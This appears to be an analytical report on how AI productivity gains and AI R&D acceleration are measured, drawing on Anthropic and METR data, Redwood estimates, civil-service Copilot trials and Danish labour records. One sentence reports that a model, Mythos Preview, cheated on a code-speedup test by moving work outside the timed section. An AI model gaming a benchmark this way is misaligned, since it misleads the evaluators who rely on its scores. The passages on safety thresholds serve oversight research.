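A choice described in a footnote affects the estimate more than either change. The January report used a million conversations, ten times as many as before, so it included many more rare tasks. When Anthropic counted every task with at least 15 conversations, the implied gain was about 5 percentage points a year. It chose to count only tasks with at least 200, because that reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points. At a fivefold speedup, a gain of 5 points a year would mean that AI covers about 31% of work by wages, rather than the 11% implied by 1.8 points. The conversations alone can't establish which share is right, because they don't show how much of each task people do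 with Claude.

### Are the conversations typical?

This is also METR's main objection to the estimate. O*NET's tasks are broad. One task for secretaries is to prepare invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements and other documents. If Claude writes a memo five times as fast as a secretary could, Tamkin and McCrory's calculation treats all the work in that task as five times as fast, including invoices that the secretary still prepares in the usual way.

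If only a quarter of the original work in each group resembled what people bring to Claude, the share of work that AI speeds up would be 2.75% instead of 11%, and the gain would be about 4% (0.0275 × 1.61). The quarter is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the true share. METR argues that if people shift enough towards the kinds of memo that Claude writes well, even an enormous speedup in the transcripts could come with a very small gain in value.

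Anthropic accepts that people probably choose tasks they expect Claude to help with. It also says its estimate could be too low in the long run, because models will improve and companies may reorganise their work around them. Those are good reasons to expect larger gains later, but they don't make the 2025 conversations more typical of the work people were already doing. The estimate of 1.8 points a year therefore still looks too high for the models of that time.

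### Seven people and 5,305 transcripts

Transcripts from coding agents record more of the work than chats do, including the code. METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff, all produced in January 2026. Amy Deng, who developed the method, had one model summarise the agent's actions and another, GPT-5, estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful part of each session. She instructed GPT-5 to exclude work the user had rejected and time spent setting up agents.

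She measured the time people spent with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person had typed at least one message, rather than relying on a model. A window counted once even if several agents were running. This is better than a guess, but it can miss half an hour that a developer spends reading the agent's code without typing, and it can count a one-word message as ten minutes.

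GPT-5's estimates imply that the tasks would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person. Deng calls these figures a "soft upper bound" on the true gain in productivity, partly because GPT-5 probably overestimated how long the tasks would take by hand. When METR's staff estimated 34 of the transcripts themselves, GPT-5's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of theirs, but mostly higher. GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. Its estimates also assumed a generic engineer, while METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in. Several staff members judged their own speedup over a few days of work, and all gave a lower figure than GPT-5 had.

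Some of the work done with AI would not have been done without it. For one person whose pull requests METR checked, such work made up about 47% of the estimated hours. If eight hours with an agent produce what would have taken 80 by hand, the speedup is tenfold. If 47% of those 80 hours went to extra work that was worth nothing, only 42 hours count and the speedup falls to 5.3 times. The extra work was presumably worth something, so the gain in value would be between 5.3 and 10 times.

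The transcripts also leave out the rest of the workday. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding four times as fast with AI and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would have taken 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 hours, or 2.5 times as long.

The person with the largest savings usually had more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR's trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they would not have captured any benefit from running several agents at once. The sample included only seven people, so the pattern could have other causes. The additional tasks may also have been less valuable.

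### Tracking change over time

Inaccurate time estimates can still be useful for comparisons if they are always wrong by the same amount. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long each pull request in the public repository for OpenAI's Codex would have taken by hand. The estimates agreed closely on which pull requests were larger, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but for the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

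The models' estimates are therefore better for comparing periods than for measuring a gain. Epoch AI added up the estimated hours of work that each of 41 core contributors produced on each day they worked. The share of these days with more than 24 hours' worth of output rose from 1% in the last quarter of 2025 to 8% in the second quarter of 2026. Different models might have put both percentages higher or lower, but Epoch AI used the same models in the same way for both periods. The rise is good evidence that contributors were producing more code per day, though the code may also have become wordier or the project may have moved on to different work.

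METR's survey applied the same idea to people, using the same wording for every year. Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. If they exaggerate by the same proportion every year, the 2025 and 2026 figures are both too high, but the growth between them, about 1.5 times (2 / 1.3), is correct.

That is a big assumption, particularly because respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory a year later. That figure is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed in early 2025, when AI was slowing them down. The true growth could be larger than 1.5 if people's judgment has improved since then, or smaller if excitement about AI has grown faster than its usefulness. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would replace memories with recorded answers and show whether the forecast of 2.5 held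 up. It also recommends asking managers, who may be less biased about their employees' gains than the employees themselves. Small samples would make any trend harder to see, and sample size was among the problems METR (2026) found in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

Fixed wording is not enough to compare results over time if the people or the tasks change. Anthropic (2026) reported in the June edition of its Economic Index that chats no longer fully capture how people use Claude, because more of the work happens in long sessions with agents. If the hardest tasks move from chats to agents, the average time saved per chat could fall even as AI becomes more useful. For the same edition, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to records of how they used Claude. Such data can show whether people who expect more from AI also give it more work, but showing whether they get more done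 requires records of their finished work, which their employers are more likely to have.

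## AI companies' measurements of their own staff

The best evidence for large gains comes from the companies that make the models. Their employees use AI more heavily than almost anyone, often get new models before the public, and leave detailed records of their work. Anthropic has published the most, and its figures range from eight times as much code per engineer to overall progress less than twice as fast. Both figures could be true, because researchers can write far more code without the company's models improving much faster.

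Anthropic has reasons to prefer high figures in some cases and low ones in others. Tom's Hardware noted that the eightfold figure came out days after the company filed to go public, when signs of fast progress would appeal to investors. But Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress, which gives the company a reason to prefer estimates of the overall speedup below twofold.

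### Eight times as much code

The eightfold figure counts lines of code merged per engineer per day. According to Anthropic, this number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it. It reached 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

Anthropic attributes this output to the "typical engineer", but the figure is a mean. If ten engineers used to merge equal amounts of code, and now nine merge four times as much and one merges 44 times as much, the mean has risen eightfold but the typical engineer's output has risen only fourfold. The count of engineers includes everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months, so the figure would rise if occasional contributors stopped coding, though there is no sign that they did.

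Anthropic doesn't reward engineers for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the code. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though not all agree.

Some of the new code does work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had presumably not thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

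### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the output

Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research Anthropic's staff get done if they produce eight times as much code. He assumed that they spent half their time coding before AI, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work (σ) is 1, coding still takes half their time and research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5 = 2.83.

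When the starting point is how much faster AI makes coding, the answer depends heavily on σ. Kwa started instead from how much code people produced, which already reflects any change in how they divide their time. The uplift then hardly depends on σ:

| σ | Coding speedup needed for 8× code | Coding share after AI | Other work done, compared with before | Uplift in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 1.93 | 2.56 |
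| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 1.00 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 0.34 | 2.91 |

At σ = 0.5, extra code is a poor substitute for other work, so researchers spend less time coding. They can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes them 23 times as fast at it. The extra code adds little, but they also get 66% more of their other work done. At σ = 2, code is a good substitute, so they spend most of the day on it and give up two thirds of their other work. The extra code is worth more, but it has to make up for that loss, so the overall gain is nearly the same as at σ = 0.5.

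They cancel this closely partly by luck. Kwa shows that a small change in σ makes no difference when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. If code output had only quadrupled, the uplift would be 2.14 at σ = 0.5 and 1.87 at σ = 2.

The coding share matters much more. Kwa used 50% because it was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable, and he considers it very uncertain. A share of 35%, in the middle of the range that seemed reasonable for agents in ordinary software jobs, would give an uplift of 8^0.35 = 2.07. The 17% of their time that Microsoft's developers spent on coding alone would give 1.42. Researchers at an AI company may well spend a larger share of their time coding than those developers did, and Anthropic could measure this.

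Code output could not have risen eightfold under the strict conditions of Amdahl's law (σ = 0), where code and other work stay in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, researchers could only use the freed half of the day to double their other work, which would need only twice as much code. Kwa concludes that σ is at least 0.5, because anything lower would require an implausibly large speedup.

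The estimate from public GitHub projects put σ at about 0.25. If σ is the same at Anthropic, either many of the new lines are less useful than the old ones or researchers are spending more time on code than is good for their research. The eightfold figure is consistent with either explanation.

### Wordy code, unneeded code and coding for fun

Kwa thinks the uplift is probably above two, but gives three reasons why it might not be. One is that AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. He calculates that the pull requests of ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. If Claude uses 1.83 times as many lines as a person would for the same work, the eightfold increase in code is equivalent to a 4.4-fold increase (8 / 1.83).

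He put that number into a version of the model in which AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code. This gives an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66 if Claude's code is no wordier, and 1.84 to 2.08 if it is. He doubts that wordiness can explain much more of the increase. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and the models since then don't seem much wordier, yet output has more than tripled.

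Researchers may also be writing a lot of code that is barely useful. At METR, people have built web pages to display the progress of long AI runs, and have redone a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. Such code should still have some minimum value if people use their time sensibly. Someone who spends an hour with AI on a tool that would have taken 25 hours by hand presumably thinks the tool is worth at least an hour of other work, or 1/25 of the time needed to build it by hand.

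Kwa's third reason is that people don't always use their time sensibly. They may write code because working with agents is fun or convenient, even when thinking about the results of the last experiment would help their research more.

Others at METR disagree with how much Kwa infers from one number. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials with developers, finds a twofold uplift plausible. He also thinks the real increase in code could be close to 2.5 times, if AI is 1.5 times as wordy and about half the code has very little value. If half of working time is spent on coding, that would mean an uplift of only about 1.6. Kwa's own best guess for the uplift is 2.5. Anthropic could use its data to narrow this gap by checking how wordy its code is and how much of it anyone uses.

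The true figure could also be higher than 2.83, because Kwa left out any help AI gave with other work. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.22.

### What the staff say

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with a model called Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the extra work that people take on only because AI makes it easy.

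Under Amdahl's law, a fourfold speedup is possible only if AI helps with work that previously took up more than three quarters of the time. The respondents therefore reported large gains well beyond coding, unless they were counting extra work of lower value. Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about what the question meant. The company still considers it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

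Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises how Anthropic first presented the result in its system card, the document it published with Mythos Preview in April. The card gave an average of about 4x but left out the question and how long people had spent answering it. It was also unclear whether Anthropic believed the number.

"Four times as productive" could mean only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. Redwood prefers a stricter measure, which requires AI to be as useful to a company as having all its employees do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Hiring four times as many people would be worth much less, since they would have to coordinate.

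Redwood guessed about 1.55 on the strict measure, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and said the guess had low confidence and low precision. It also thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Anthropic has since explained more about the question, which answers part of the criticism.

Redwood would like a third party to survey employees who understand the different definitions, even if they aren't typical of the staff. This would reduce misunderstandings, but the people who have thought most about AI's effects may also have the strongest views on them. METR had similar complaints about an earlier survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It objected to the survey's framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the level of risk.

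### Which research tasks AI can do

Tests on specific tasks help explain where a large uplift could come from. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic excluded some attempts in which Mythos Preview cheated by moving work outside the part being timed. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. The exact multiple depends on how inefficient the original code was, so it does not show how much faster a real training run would be.

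In another test, agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

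Both tasks had a clear score, which let the AI try many things and keep what worked. Research also requires judgment about what to try. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked Mythos Preview for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the model's suggestion better 64% of the time. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are useful for a second opinion, but these results don't show that they have better judgment than researchers.

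Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended tasks from its staff rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged each session and counted it as a success if Claude had clearly done the task without needing corrections.

An agent's success rate limits how much it can speed up work. Suppose a researcher spends 15 minutes instructing an agent on a three-hour task and checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. At a success rate of 26%, the task takes 2.5 hours on average, a 1.2x speedup. At 76%, it takes about one hour, a 3.1x speedup. The 15 minutes is an assumption, and a failed attempt may still save some of the work. Staff also choose which tasks to give to Claude, so the success rate across all their work is probably lower.

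Epoch AI estimates that the core contributors to OpenAI's Codex produced more than 24 hours' worth of code on only 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026. That is a threefold gain in an eight-hour day, so their gain was threefold or less on the other 92% of days, although they may have done other work that doesn't appear in the public code.

### Why progress speeds up less than researchers do

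An AI company needs computing power as well as researchers. Suppose a researcher takes two days to write an experiment, which then runs on the company's chips for two days. If AI cuts the writing to half a day, the researcher can write four times as many experiments, but the company can't run them all if its chips were already fully used. The researcher can use the extra time to choose better experiments or make them use less computing power, so progress still speeds up, but by less than a factor of four.

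Redwood's rough formula for this is:

Speedup of research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

Redwood also assumes that about two thirds of AI progress comes from research and one third from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. With the same computing power as before, overall progress therefore speeds up by 2/3 × (speedup of research) + 1/3:

| Researcher uplift | Speedup of research | Speedup of overall progress |
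|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood's guess) | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2.83 (Kwa's model at σ = 1) | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 5.3 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

A company's staff could therefore be four times as productive while its models improve less than twice as fast. Anthropic reconciled its own numbers this way in April. Its system card, as quoted by Kwa, described AI's contribution as "well short of" a sustained doubling of overall progress.

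Redwood and Anthropic still disagree about how much researcher uplift speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed, or roughly 40. In Redwood's formula, an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast. For that uplift to only double the pace, the exponent on researcher uplift would have to be about 0.25 instead of 0.55, and a fourfold uplift would then make progress only 1.28 times as fast. Redwood considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the speedup from a fourfold uplift between 1.34 and 2.09 times. Anthropic has not published the method behind its estimate, so outsiders can't tell which of its assumptions differ from Redwood's.

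Anthropic also had more direct reasons for its conclusion. Mythos Preview was a bigger improvement than the earlier trend predicted, but the people involved said that the advances behind it came from human research, with little help from the models of the time. In their first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff credited it with several major research contributions. Anthropic looked into these and found that they were real but smaller than they had first seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

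Growth in computing power can also speed up progress without help from AI. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which on its own would increase the total input to research by a factor of 3^0.45 = 1.6. A measured acceleration therefore does not by itself show that AI caused it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's official estimate of AI's effect rose gradually during 2026. In June, the company still saw no sustained doubling caused by AI, based partly on unpublished internal measures. In August, it again put the effect below a doubling, but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its most concrete tests (Benzinga, 2026).

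The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on it. The team examined the performance of released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) says that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

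*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, rather than how productive individual researchers were. METR used an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. It estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had during the comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025.

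This approach avoids most of the problems with lines of code and surveys. Wordy code and enjoyable side projects don't raise a model's score, and the result includes any delays from code review or chip shortages. But benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of finished work, and METR's evidence came mostly from tasks with clear answers, on which AI tends to improve fastest.

The estimate is also imprecise. It ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

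METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's statement that human research caused the jump in Mythos Preview.

If progress is twice as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, depending on how one divides the credit. In Redwood's formula, that would require a researcher uplift of roughly 3.5 to 4.2. If the true acceleration is only 1.4, the uplift would be about 2. This conversion relies on Redwood's guesses and is weak evidence about March, when Anthropic's staff had older models. But it makes an uplift of two or more at Anthropic by October look more likely than the code figures alone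 do.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Anthropic had reported earlier in 2026 that human code review had become a bottleneck, and that its staff were producing more ideas than the company could pursue. Both findings can be true if Anthropic is removing bottlenecks as it finds them. For instance, a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to its code. Anthropic calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past failures of its website.

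Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold is disputed. As Cotra (2026) describes the current policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI to be a plausible cause, though not necessarily of the entire doubling. She quotes the company as telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed it.

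Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say when they depended on redacted evidence, but readers have to trust its judgment on how well that evidence supports them.

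In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR saw, put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

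## Trials and employment records in other professions

Researchers studying other professions have mostly found the same pattern as in software. AI makes some tasks several times as fast, but office workers report that it saves them only a few percent of their workday, and Danish records show no effect on average pay or working hours. Nearly all of these studies cover chatbots and writing assistants from 2024 or earlier, so their figures are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

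### Customer support

Customer support is unusually easy to study because companies already count the problems each worker resolves. The economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used such counts from a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare workers who had the tool with workers still waiting for it. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI, reports that the study covered 5,179 support workers. Those with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Customers' mood also improved, and fewer workers quit.

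The 14% is a gain in finished work, so it needs no conversion with Amdahl's law. Companies that sell or use such tools tend to quote a different number. According to the same survey, companies have reported cutting average response times by about 40%. Replying is only one part of solving a customer's problem, so a company could cut response time by 40% while resolving 14% more issues.

New and less skilled workers gained the most, while the most skilled gained little or nothing. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that the assistant spread the best workers' habits to everyone else. If so, the best workers had little to learn from it, and a company staffed mostly by veterans should expect a gain of less than 14%. Junior developers likewise gained more from GitHub's Copilot than senior developers did.

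AI tools may hinder experts. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found signs that AI can disrupt top performers' workflows. METR's experienced developers had a similar problem in early 2025, when they spent time checking suggestions about code they already knew well.

### Summaries, emails and slides

Office work is more varied than customer support, and so are AI's effects on it. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) includes a small test of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Excel that is separate from GitHub's coding tool. Researchers watched 11 British civil servants do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst then scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which came from Copilot users.

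| Task | Time without Copilot | Time with Copilot | Change in time | Accuracy, without → with | Quality, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 41:34 | 12:37 | −70% | 2.5 → 4 | 3 → 4 |
| Making slides | 18:30 | 10:47 | −42% | 5 → 1.5 | 2 → 1 |
| Writing emails | 7:43 | 7:30 | −3% | 4 → 4.3 | 3.5 → 4.7 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 20:33 | 25:01 | +22% | 2.7 → 1.5 | 2.7 → 1.5 |

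Copilot users summarised reports 3.3 times as fast and did it better. They made slides 1.7 times as fast, but the slides were much less accurate, so a study that measured only time would have counted this as a success. They were slower and worse at the data analysis. The test had so few participants that differences in skill could explain much of these results, and the department treats it as a supplement to its other evidence.

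An earlier test at Trane Technologies gave very similar results for two of these tasks. According to *Evaluation of Task Specific Productivity Improvements* (2024), 63 employees took part, and half of them could use the company's AI assistant. The improvement was 69% for summarising a text, 45.9% for writing instructions, 24.8% for preparing an outline and only 3.3% for writing an email.

The close agreement between the two tests is partly luck, but the order makes sense. Summarising a long report by hand mostly means reading it, and AI can do the reading. Someone who wants a short email has to tell the AI what to say, which can take about as long as writing the email.

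The assistant at Trane also wrote longer texts than people did. The researchers warn that long emails and reports take more time to read, or lead recipients to use AI to shorten them. The test did not measure the recipients' time, just as a developer's own figures omit the extra time reviewers spend on wordy code.

### 26 minutes a day in the British civil service

The British government tested the same product on a much larger scale, giving Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months in late 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, according to *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains* (Werner, 2025). *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports an average saving of 19 minutes a day, or about 4%, in the Department for Work and Pensions, where 3,549 staff used Copilot for six months.

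The Department for Business and Trade's findings on its own 1,000 licences, which were part of the cross-government trial, were less encouraging. It found no robust evidence that the time people saved was making them more productive (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*).

Much of the apparent contradiction between the two results comes from the questions staff were asked. The cross-government figure is an average of the time people said they saved. The department instead asked its staff to keep a diary for a week. For each task they did with Copilot, they recorded how long it took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, whether they used its output, and whether they would normally have done the task at all.

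The last two questions make a large difference. If someone threw the output away, the department counted the time they had spent as a loss. It did the same for tasks that people did only because they had Copilot. These are some of the average savings per task, in hours:

| Task | As reported | Unused output counted as a loss | New tasks counted as a loss too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
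| Analysing data | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Making presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The apparent time saving for drafting documents hardly changes, because people mostly drafted things they had to write anyway. The saving for brainstorming falls by three quarters. Images are an extreme case, because people believed that Copilot saved them an hour and a half on each image, but many did not use the image or would not have made one without Copilot.

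The department did not convert these figures into minutes per day, but its data allow a rough calculation. Multiplying the average saving for each type of task by the number of times people recorded that task, adding the results, and dividing by the 300 diaries and five working days gives a reported saving of about 56 minutes a day. The saving falls to about 47 minutes if unused output is counted as a loss, and to about 24 if new tasks are also counted as a loss.

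By the strictest method, the department's staff saved about as much time as the 26 minutes in the cross-government trial. That method is probably too strict, because it counts a new task as a pure loss even though someone evidently thought it worth doing. If the times in the diaries are right, the gain in value was between 24 and 47 minutes a day.

The times recorded in the diaries may be inaccurate. People were still guessing how long the work would have taken without Copilot, and only 32% of licence holders returned a usable diary. Of those respondents, 82% had volunteered for the pilot, compared with about 70% of all licence holders. Some results from the observed tasks also differed from the diaries. For example, people reported saving time on data analysis, but Copilot users in the observed test took longer.

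The department's doubts about productivity rest on less evidence than the diary findings do. It held a discussion with a few staff who had no licence, and they had not noticed any improvement in colleagues who did. But few people would notice a colleague getting 5% more done. According to the evaluation, measuring productivity was not one of its key aims, and it collected little data on the subject. The lack of evidence for a gain therefore doesn't show that there was none.

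Workers also do not necessarily use saved time to do more work. Some civil servants told interviewers that they had moved on to more strategic tasks, while others used the time for training or a lunchtime walk. A walk benefits the employee but does not add to the department's output that day.

Some benefits had little to do with saving time. One user with a hearing disability no longer had to concentrate completely in every meeting, because Copilot kept a record of what people said. Neurodiverse staff were more satisfied with the tool than other staff, and a user with dyslexia felt more confident about writing reports. Like the developers at BNY Mellon, most people in the pilot liked the tool, with 72% saying they were satisfied or very satisfied.

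### How much of the day did Copilot touch?

The time saved suggests that people used Copilot for only a small part of the job. Suppose it sped up everything they used it for as much as it sped up summaries, by a factor of 3.3. To save 26 minutes a day, they would have had to use it for work that took about 37 minutes by hand and 11 with Copilot. Those 37 minutes are 8% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. By Amdahl's law, with P = 8%, even an instant Copilot could have made the whole job only 1.09 times as fast.

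If Copilot only doubled the speed of these tasks, the same saving would mean a P of 12% and a limit of 1.13. Microsoft's usage records also suggest that P was low. The average licence holder took 72 actions with Copilot over 63 working days, or little more than one a day. A better version of Copilot would therefore have changed little unless people had also used it for more of their work.

Civil servants in legal and policy roles told the department that Copilot was less suitable for them because their work depends on context and exact wording. Staff in human resources and communications, who handle more routine documents, found it more useful. The coding share varies similarly between software teams.

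### Email and meetings at large companies

Researchers also used Microsoft's usage records to run a randomised trial without asking workers to estimate their own savings. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) describes how large companies, mostly multinationals, gave Copilot licences to randomly chosen workers for at least six months. The researchers tracked how workers with and without a licence handled email, meetings and documents.

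On average, only 38% of licence holders used Copilot in a given week. Most companies also kept their highest-priority workers out of the trial, because participants had only an even chance of getting a licence. The researchers could track the use of Copilot but not other AI tools, so some people without a licence may have been using a chatbot. For these reasons, the trial probably shows smaller effects than a company would get from giving the tool to its keenest users.

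*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports that people with Copilot opened fewer individual emails, which the researchers attribute to Copilot summarising messages for them. Workers had been attending about ten Teams meetings a week, and having a licence raised this by an estimated 0.2. The estimate for those who used Copilot was higher, at 0.46, because it assigns the whole change to them. Some of the extra meetings were probably Copilot training sessions, since the number of large meetings rose only at the very start.

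The contrast between email and meetings fits what is known about software teams. One person can decide to read a summary instead of 20 messages, but cancelling a meeting requires the agreement of the other attendees, many of whom had no Copilot licence in this trial. A company that gave Copilot to whole teams might see a different result.

These records measure activity but not its results. A worker who opens fewer emails may have saved an hour or missed an important message, and the data would not show either.

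### Pay and hours in Denmark

If AI made workers much more productive, it might eventually affect their pay or hours. Denmark is a good place to check because its tax authorities record every employee's pay, hours and occupation each month. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, can also send a survey to every citizen's digital mailbox and link the answers to those records. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used the records and a survey to study 11 occupations in which chatbots should be most useful, including accountants, journalists, teachers, lawyers, office clerks and software developers.

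In the economists' latest survey, from late 2024, about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces said whether they used chatbots and what their employers did to encourage it. The economists then used difference-in-differences to compare how pay and hours changed for users and non-users after the launch of ChatGPT. The records run to December 2024, two years after the launch.

The study found no effect on earnings, hours or hourly wages, and its estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day, for people who reported large gains, and in each of the 11 occupations. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not hire more people or employ fewer people than other workplaces.

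An early version of Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) ruled out effects larger than 1% and put the average time saving at 3%. A revision under the same title adds that even early adopters showed no effect. The latest version, which has a new title, gives a wider limit and focuses more on how work has changed while the averages have stayed stable.

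This is strong evidence about pay but weaker evidence about productivity. If AI saves 3% of working time and employers pass on a third of the gain, pay rises by 1%, which is too little for the latest estimates to rule out. Recorded hours may not change either, because most people who save time spend it on other work. In the survey, 85% of chatbot users said they did this. The economists had companies' financial data only up to 2022, so they could not check whether companies that adopted chatbots sold more.

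In workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, paid for the tools and trained people to use them, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. But pay rose no faster for people who reported substantial gains than for non-users. They may have overestimated their savings, or their employers may have kept the benefit, and the employment records cannot show which explanation is right.

### What changed beneath the averages

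Chatbots did change what people do at work. About 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots in workplaces where the employer did nothing to promote them, compared with about 17% where the employer had active initiatives. Some of the new tasks resemble code review, such as checking the quality of AI output or making sure it follows the rules. Others involve writing policies on how to use the tools.

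Users were also more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT appeared, most often to become IT support specialists or office clerks. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Chatbots may have helped them do jobs they lacked the expertise for, just as chatbots seem to help inexperienced support workers. But people often change occupation because the new one pays better, so AI may not explain the whole difference. Too few people switched to affect the average.

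Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI has fallen in Denmark, as it has in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, and found that the decline was not concentrated in the first group. This makes it unlikely that companies were simply replacing young staff with the chatbots they had bought. But the comparison, like the records from software companies, would not reveal a slowdown in hiring across all workplaces.

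In a survey of firms by Yotzov and colleagues (2026), which Humlum and Vestergaard cite in support of their findings, many firms had adopted generative AI but few saw much effect on employment or on productivity measured by revenue. These are still impressions, though managers may be less biased than workers judging their own speed.

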